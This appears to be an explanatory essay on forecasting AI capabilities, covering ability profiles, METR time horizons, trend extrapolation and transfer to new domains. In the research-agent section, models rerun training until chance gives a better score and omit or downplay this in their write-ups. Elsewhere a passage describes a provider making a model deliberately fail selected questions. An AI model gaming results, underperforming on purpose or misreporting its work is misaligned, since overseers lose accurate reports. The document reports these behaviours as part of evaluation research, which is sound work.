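When *Nature* published the study in April 2026, the press statements were more confident. In AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a co-author says the method predicts with "around 90% accuracy" whether a model will solve a new task. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) extends the claim to tasks the model has never encountered, but gives no accuracy figure.

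Accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, differs from AUROC and can overstate a forecaster's skill. Babbage fails about 90% of the questions, so always predicting failure for it would be about 90% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. Always predicting success for o1 would be 84% accurate. The 2025 preprint scores its predictions by AUROC and calibration error. For the two models that Microsoft names, the AUROC is 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks but 0.83 and 0.82 on withheld benchmarks. To interpret a claim of 90% accuracy, a buyer needs to know which model it applies to, how often that model succeeds anyway, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

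### Abilities inferred from many systems

ADeLe gets a task's difficulty from reading it. Older methods get it from the results of many test-takers. In item response theory, which exam boards use, the chance that someone with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. If the question has four options and the candidate's ability equals its difficulty, P is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Statisticians estimate the abilities and the difficulties together from a table of who answered what. A question that nobody has attempted has no estimate of β, so the standard theory can't be used to predict the result. One variant, the linear logistic test model, calculates difficulty from a list of rated demands and does work for new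 questions. However, it gives each candidate a single ability, not a profile.

Factor models look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. In the simplest version,

x = Lf + e

where x is a system's list of scores, f its hidden abilities, L the strength with which each ability affects each score, and e the error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two attempts to apply this to language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, whereas Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, found a general factor that affected every test. Zhou and colleagues think the conclusions differ because the models did. Human populations are fairly stable, but the population of language models changes every few months.

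Kearns also argues that because larger models do better at almost everything, a factor that looks like an ability may only reflect size. One of Burnell's three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Computer scientists' methods that account for size, such as observational scaling laws, have a different flaw. Ruan and colleagues compress benchmark scores into a few components and treat these as capabilities. The compression doesn't allow for errors specific to one test, so a benchmark with confusing instructions distorts the capability estimates.

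Kearns's structured capabilities model separates the three things. If n is the number of parameters, w the effect of size on each ability, and u whatever size doesn't explain, then

f = w log n + u
x = Lf + e

A model can thus be better at something than its size suggests, and a benchmark can be misleading without changing the estimate of ability. Kearns applied this approach to 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It fit the data better than an ordinary factor model did, and the dominant factor that had looked like size disappeared. The estimated abilities also predicted scores on withheld groups of questions more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

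This is useful for working out what a set of benchmarks measures, but less so for a wholly untested task. The withheld questions came from the same collection as the rest, and all were multiple choice. Developers of leading commercial models often keep parameter counts secret. Ruan and colleagues forecast a strong model's score on a task from weaker models' scores on the same task. If no model has been tried on the task, there is no data to link the abilities to the score.

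### Profiles for jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to apply ability profiles to workplace tasks. They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 benchmark questions, using a new list of 18 abilities. Two language models rated the questions on each ability. Their ratings hardly agreed on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those two. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability tended to demand certain others. One of the dropped abilities was prospective memory (remembering to do something later), which anyone running a three-month materials project would need every day.

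Most jobs have no collection of written-out tasks to rate on the same scales, so the researchers surveyed employees instead, using answers from 410 people in six lines of work. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it most relied on. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by those points.

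Points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. A hotel receptionist and a treaty negotiator might both give 40 points to language, although the negotiator needs far greater language ability. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot, not as probabilities of success.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the systems barely changed between activities, because employees gave most of their points to much the same abilities each time. The scores therefore mainly show which system is better overall. The systems' ability profiles may be more informative. All six systems were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. Those weaknesses are a reason for caution if a developer wants a model to run a laboratory.

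### Where the ratings run out

A profile is least reliable near the top of the scale, where the most important claims tend to be. ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still got many of those right. With so few failures, the position of the curve depends on an assumption by Zhou and colleagues that success falls to zero by level 20. They give this imaginary point half of the total weight in the fit, so an ability of 5.5 is partly a product of that choice. The problem has grown because developers have since released much stronger models than o1. If a new model gets nearly all of the questions right, the results won't show where its limit is. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. The workplace study has an even lower ceiling, since none of its questions reaches level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities.

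Predictions of failure need particular care, because both studies tested models on text alone, without a scaffold, and Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at "low" reasoning effort. A shortfall in the profile is evidence about the model in that set-up, and better elicitation might remove it. For example, Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that tracks objects in the background could make up for a model's weakness at tracking them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could use the published rubrics to decide which questions its model should deliberately fail, and so produce a believable profile of a weaker model.

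A rating also can't cover a demand that nobody thought to include. The ADeLe rubrics have no scale for recovering from one's own earlier mistakes or for noticing that a furnace has drifted. The Volume scale does reflect a project's length, and other researchers predict success from task length alone, but a long project may be hard for reasons largely unrelated to its length. Raters may also list demands that the system doesn't face. Prunty and colleagues give programming as an example, since people rely on planning and practised procedures, while a language model may succeed largely by matching patterns.

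The biggest uncertainty is how much more accuracy the predictions would lose on real work. The withheld benchmarks were new to the classifier, but Zhou and colleagues chose all 20 benchmarks by the same rules. Each question had to have an objectively correct answer that a program could check. They excluded tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, and later removed questions on which two automatic graders disagreed. A materials project breaks most of these rules. Moving to a new benchmark lowered the AUROC for o1 by 0.14, and moving to a laboratory would probably lower it by more. Zhou and colleagues expect that a more varied set of questions would restore much of the lost accuracy, but they have not tested this.

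A developer who tests the model on a few hundred decisions from finished projects could use the same decisions to measure part of that drop. Chemists would rate what each decision demands and record the classifier's prediction before the model attempts it. If the AUROC on those decisions stayed near 0.75, the developer could reasonably use the ratings to identify the parts of a new project where the model is likely to fail. If it dropped close to 0.5, the developer would have no reason to trust a prediction for the project as a whole.

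## Extending trends to longer tasks and later systems

Finding out how long a task takes a person is easier than rating its demands on 18 scales, and many AI forecasts now rely on task length alone. In the materials example, the developer has results on software tasks that take a programmer a day and wants to make a claim about a three-month project, or roughly 500 working hours.

An evaluator can use task length to predict how the same system would do on longer tasks, or to predict what later systems will do. People often treat these two extrapolations as one. For example, someone might note that the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every few months, and conclude that they will run three-month projects by a certain year. This conclusion assumes both that the growth will continue and that results on tasks of a few hours are a good guide to tasks of several months, and each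 assumption needs its own evidence.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the standard measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do timed tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

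METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a system can work alone. The name misleads people, since systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

To get from the marks to a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve like those in the ADeLe study, with the logarithm of human time in place of rated demand. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices. For a system with a 50% horizon of h and a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

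p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ADeLe formula, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula in terms of odds is easier to work with:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

GPT-5, a long-outdated model that OpenAI released in August 2025, illustrates the calculation. METR put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes (2 hours 17 minutes), and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives METR's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. If the odds of success on a task of t minutes are (137/t)^β, then an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, gives (137/25)^β = 4, so β is about 0.815. For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, the odds are (137/960)^0.815, or about 0.205, which is a 17% chance of success.

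### Other curves through the same points

The 17% depends on the shape of the curve as well as on GPT-5. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler shape in 2025, in which a system has the same risk of failing in every minute of human time, and so has a half-life like a radioactive atom. Later analysts fitted Weibull curves, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

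S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the scale, and a κ below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as t grows. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that one such analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two horizons has a κ of 0.67, within that range. The table compares the three curves.

| Length of task for a person | Logistic | Weibull | Constant risk |
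|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 500 hours | 1.2% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree at the two task lengths used to fit them, but their predicted success rates differ by a factor of two at 16 hours. At 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, the logistic curve still predicts a success rate that a well-funded laboratory might accept, while the Weibull curve predicts almost no chance of success. METR tested several curves on task families withheld from the fitting, and the Weibull curve predicted about as well as the ordinary logistic one. These results give little reason to prefer either curve, so any estimate for a three-month project would depend mostly on which one was chosen.

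All of these curves also assume that human time tracks difficulty for the AI in the same way at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks, and it could level off or rise more steeply beyond the lengths METR has tested.

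### Which tasks make up the 50%

A 50% success rate could mean that a system has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

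Across all the systems, repeated attempts at the same task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent and the standard curve gave the right probabilities.

For anyone who can retry a task, it matters a lot whether a model's failures are random or confined to particular tasks. If GPT-5 had an independent 17% chance on each attempt at a 16-hour task, ten attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one success. But if it always solved 17% of such tasks and never solved the others, nine further attempts would add nothing. The truth is probably in between. An evaluator can't tell from an untested task's length alone which group it belongs to, so they also need to know what the task involves.

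The same mixture makes it hard to learn how risk changes during a long task. Because κ is below 1 in the Weibull fits, Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, a model that got through the first month of the materials project would be more likely to get through the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that comparing different tasks can't show this. Suppose a model attempts 100 projects on which it has a 50% chance of failing each month, and 100 on which it has a 5% chance. In the first month it fails on about 28% of the projects. In the third month it fails on about 15% of those remaining, because most of them are the easier ones, although no project has become safer. To find out whether risk falls during a task, evaluators would have to follow runs of the same task step by step.

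### Running short of long tasks

The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 contains 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours. METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

This became a problem within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. After correcting a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model's horizon is near the upper limit of the suite's task lengths, better results can even lower the estimate. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a gentler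 slope, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct this.

Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate. Leaving out the tasks METR had published reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also suspects that its longest tasks take less time than their labels indicate, because the largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

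METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. It also has more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, and models do worse on these than on coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a clear check for success to remain difficult to establish. Longer tasks are also expensive to build and to time.

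Spending more money would not settle what a horizon of several months means. In a January note on the limits of the measure, one of the original authors points out that most months-long work involves other people, whereas every METR task is self-contained (METR, 2026). A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none. The results don't show which, because no METR task includes an exchange with a human. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions the concept itself, since it is hard to see how a time horizon would describe what set Isaac Newton apart from other people.

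Long tasks may be easier than their length suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that nobody can usefully divide the debugging of one failing test among several people, but that a month of software work splits into pieces fairly well. If every long project were a bundle of shorter ones, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this fully holds, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The materials project looks harder to divide than most software, since each experiment depends on the results of the one before.

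### From today's systems to later ones

The case for extrapolating to later systems is better. In the original study, METR tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. If D is the doubling time and h₀ the horizon at the start, the horizon after time T is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, tested how much the trend depends on the measured times humans take to complete the tasks. METR treats each task's time as exactly known and ignores the people who failed. Counting their attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version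 of the analysis.

If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would not change. That error equals 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling every 131 days it would shift a forecast date by about five months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because the doubling time itself could be wrong. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the measured times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

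The choice of tasks matters more than this reanalysis might suggest. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The projected date for a 500-hour horizon, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, also varies widely with the period used to fit the trend, even when the formula is the same.

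| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | End of 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Mid-2027 |

These dates are for software tasks like METR's, and the materials developer would still have to show that the trend applies to laboratory work. The developer would also need the longer-task assumption, since nobody has a set of 500-hour tasks to confirm that a system has reached the horizon.

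### How the forecasts fared

Forecasts from this trend have erred in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling earlier that year. On those arguments, horizons might have reached eight hours by August, but the newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

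Cotra erred the other way. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Two doublings a year would have brought it to 20 hours by December, and the long-run trend was slightly slower than that. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Then Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon was 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

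Some of that jump may have been noise, because the interval was wide. Cotra's stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length above eight hours. A true horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 38 hours by the end of December even at the slow doubling time of 196 days, which is close to the top of Cotra's range. It would reach 68 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and about 156 hours with one of 89 days.

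Both forecasters knew the data well, yet their expectations looked wrong within a few months. Forecasts from the trend should therefore include a range that covers several possible doubling times and the uncertainty in the latest horizon.

The range should also allow for a change in whatever drives the trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is only an observed pattern. In Norton's terms, the extrapolation needs support from a local fact, presumably that developers will keep improving their models at a similar rate. That may no longer be true. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.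 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same METR report as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If so, a trend fitted to years when people did nearly all of the research would give forecasts that are too low.

### Predicting scores from training compute

A forecaster might hope to do better by using a cause of progress, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, in place of the date. This works well for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute C grows:

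L(C) = E + A / C^α

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. The curve is smooth partly because loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions, each of which can get slightly better.

Benchmarks usually give no credit for slight improvements. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it will complete 8% of such tasks, and at 99% it will complete 61%. The score therefore barely changes at first and then rises suddenly. A small error in forecasting per-step accuracy also produces a large error in the forecast completion rate, because a model that is 98% accurate per step completes only 36% of tasks, compared with 61% at 99%. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities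 the model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, which can differ between two models with the same loss.

Scores also depend on what happens after the main training run. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though each model's training compute was unchanged. Most of these differences could be chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, probably because of its scaffold. Larger training runs have not reliably produced large jumps in capability either. By August 2025, as ryan_greenblatt noted, developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Progress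 that year was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. A developer who knows the next model's compute budget can therefore predict its loss fairly closely but may still be unsure whether it will complete tasks that take a person a day.

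## Whether skill in one domain carries over to another

The trends described so far come mostly from software work, but the materials developer wants to make a claim about laboratory research. That claim requires transfer, meaning that skill a system shows in one domain carries over to another.

Researchers study transfer in three main ways. The first is to test many systems in many domains and see whether the scores rise and fall together. If they do, strength in one domain usually accompanies strength in another, at least for the systems and domains tested. The second is to alter a familiar task so that it needs the same skill but a remembered answer no longer works. This shows whether a system's skill extends slightly beyond familiar material. The third is to give a system a job in a domain that nobody built it for. A first attempt in a new domain comes closest to showing what the developer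 wants to know, but such attempts are expensive, and it is hard to generalise from a handful of them.

### Systems that are good at most things

Language models that do well on a law exam also tend to do well on programming and general knowledge. This is the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies on the same pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks and gives each model a single ability score. Once some models have been tested on a benchmark, the index can predict the score of a model that has not. If a single score describes a model this well, a model that is strong in ten domains will probably be strong in an eleventh.

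But the general factor may mostly reflect size, as Kearns warned. Two unrelated skills would still rise together across a collection of small and large models. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together too, because both grow with age. Suppose that law and programming scores correlate at 0.70 across a set of models, and that each correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. Among models of equal size, the correlation that remains is

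(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.17

How well a correlation between skills supports a prediction about an untested domain depends on why the model improved. If a new model is strong because it is larger than its predecessors, a forecaster can reasonably expect it to be better at law as well as programming, since greater size tends to improve both. If the developer raised its programming score by training it on more programming, the correlation gives little reason to expect better legal work.

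The correlations also cover only the domains that have been sampled. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, and their designers tend to choose questions that separate the current models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models outside that range, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. A high place on the index may still mean that a model will do such work better than other models, but it doesn't mean that the model will do it well enough.

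### Familiar tasks with one detail changed

In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10, it is 83. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums. But base-10 sums are far more common in the text that models learn from, so a model that relies on remembered patterns should do much worse in base 9.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues paired standard tasks with altered versions, which they called counterfactual tasks. For example, they changed a programming language to number list items from 1 instead of 0, and swapped the knights and bishops in chess. They also asked simple questions to check whether the model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 and its contemporaries had some success on the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals.

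This design answers Goodman's riddle in a small way, because "can add" and "can add in base 10" predict different results in base 9. Reynolds lists this kind of deliberate variation among the main sources of support for extending a result. The tester changes a feature that might matter and holds fixed whatever the claim treats as constant. A lower score in base 9 would not by itself show that the system had been reciting memorized sums, because most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 from lack of practice.

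Later versions use harder material. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics. Some changes left the original method of solution intact, while others changed the wording only slightly but made that method useless. When the original method no longer worked, the score of o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell by about 16 percentage points, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking that it still fitted. Both models are long outdated, so the size of these drops can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The fault is still worth testing for, and doing so takes little effort. A chemist could take a published synthesis, forbid the usual starting compound, and see whether the materials model finds another route or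 repeats the published one.

### A language model designs proteins

Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI tested how well its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do the same job with reasoning and ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the designs bound to five target proteins.

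The numbers appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target and designed a small protein to attach to it. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, did the laboratory work. In a second round, the GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies.

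| Laboratory test | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The 10.9% rate is lower than the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper, but it is still a real success for a model not built for the purpose. GPT-6.2 and the specialised models achieved it together. To find out how much GPT-6.2 contributed, a tester would have to give the same specialised models shapes from a cruder source and compare the results. The much higher rates in the second round, where the models modified antibodies that could already bind, show how much success depends on the starting point.

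The average also combines very different results for individual targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five targets, so two targets account for 26 of the 35. If each target had the same number of designs, the success rates would range from about 28% to under 2%. A laboratory considering a sixth target could not assume a success rate close to 10.9%.

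Results on computer-scored tasks were also uneven, even though all the tasks concern proteins. One benchmark asks for a new protein built around a fixed structural feature. OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%. GPT-6.2, which designed the small proteins tested in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. It scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, against 50% for a specialised program, but the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. Memorised material may have helped on some of the benchmarks, as oaoage notes. The skill that carried over is therefore narrower than "protein design". Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, and tests of stability, biological activity and safety have yet to be done.

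### Agents given a research question

Two groups have tested whether models that are good at programming can do original AI research. An AI agent, meaning a model with its scaffold, already has most of the engineering skills this work requires, but it also has to decide what to try and when to give up.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique to beat a strong existing baseline, and the researchers compared the technique's improvement over that baseline with SDPO's.

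On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. An evaluator who relied on the models' reports would have believed that they had succeeded.

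Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Its score is weak evidence of inventiveness because it already knew of the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, then abandoned it after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, so part of the difficulty must be in carrying out an idea, and a lack of ideas can't fully explain the failures of Sol and Fable 5. SDPO is also a single invention, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

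Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a wider task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. They then had the papers' own authors grade each result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and access to the open internet.

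The agents did all of the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small data sets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to the text but kept the design. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors graded the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

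Two rejections can't establish a low success rate, since a system that wrote acceptable papers half the time would have two in a row rejected a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The logs are more informative than the grades. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the failures are less likely to come from a fault in one scaffold. The result holds only for the systems they tried, and they plan to test newer models and better scaffolds.

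### From checkable work to work that needs judgment

These results bear on the main dispute about transfer, which is whether skill at work that a program can check carries over to work that needs judgment. Much of developers' recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning in which programs grade the attempts. Newsroom America, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that this method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

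METR's own task suite shows little evidence of such a gap. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, looked for features that would explain why models do better on some of the suite's tasks than on others. The effects were small and mostly indistinguishable from chance. One feature, whether a task needs only known approaches, was barely significant on one measure. The post's author still believes that models are unusually strong at certain kinds of work, and suspects that the difference is easier to see outside the suite. That is plausible, because a program scores every task there.

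A November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues for METR went beyond such tasks. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than the one METR would use in its own work. Quoting only the first finding would leave out a year of improvement, and the second on its own could suggest that METR now has AI-designed evaluations it can use.

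*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, measured judgment more directly by testing whether a model could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The labels came from experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only pairs on which they felt strongly. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher agrees with these labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps only slightly better than guessing. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since a model with better taste than theirs would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with them.

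The gap may last. If developers can train a skill well only where they can grade it easily, coding will keep improving faster than judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that figures from inside AI companies show this. Naam used leading models' positions on Epoch AI's index to estimate the length of tasks they could complete 80% of the time, then compared these estimates with the length of real tasks that models complete at the same rate within the companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

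The other reading is that judgment improves in the same way, only later. If both horizons double every D days, a ratio r between them corresponds to a lag of

D × log₂ r

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a lag of roughly 22 or 15 months at the doubling times of 131 and 89 days from METR's trend. Several results are consistent with such a lag. METR's verdicts on evaluation design improved within a year, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year ago would have. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

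A steady lag would keep the ratio constant, so if Naam is right that the ratio is growing, that counts against the simplest version of this reading. But one side of Naam's comparison is estimated from an index rather than measured as a horizon, and the growth covers only a few months. The two sets of tasks also differ in more than whether a program can check them. Real work comes with unclear instructions and unfamiliar code, and an expert can reject a solution that an automatic marker would pass. Employees may also give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

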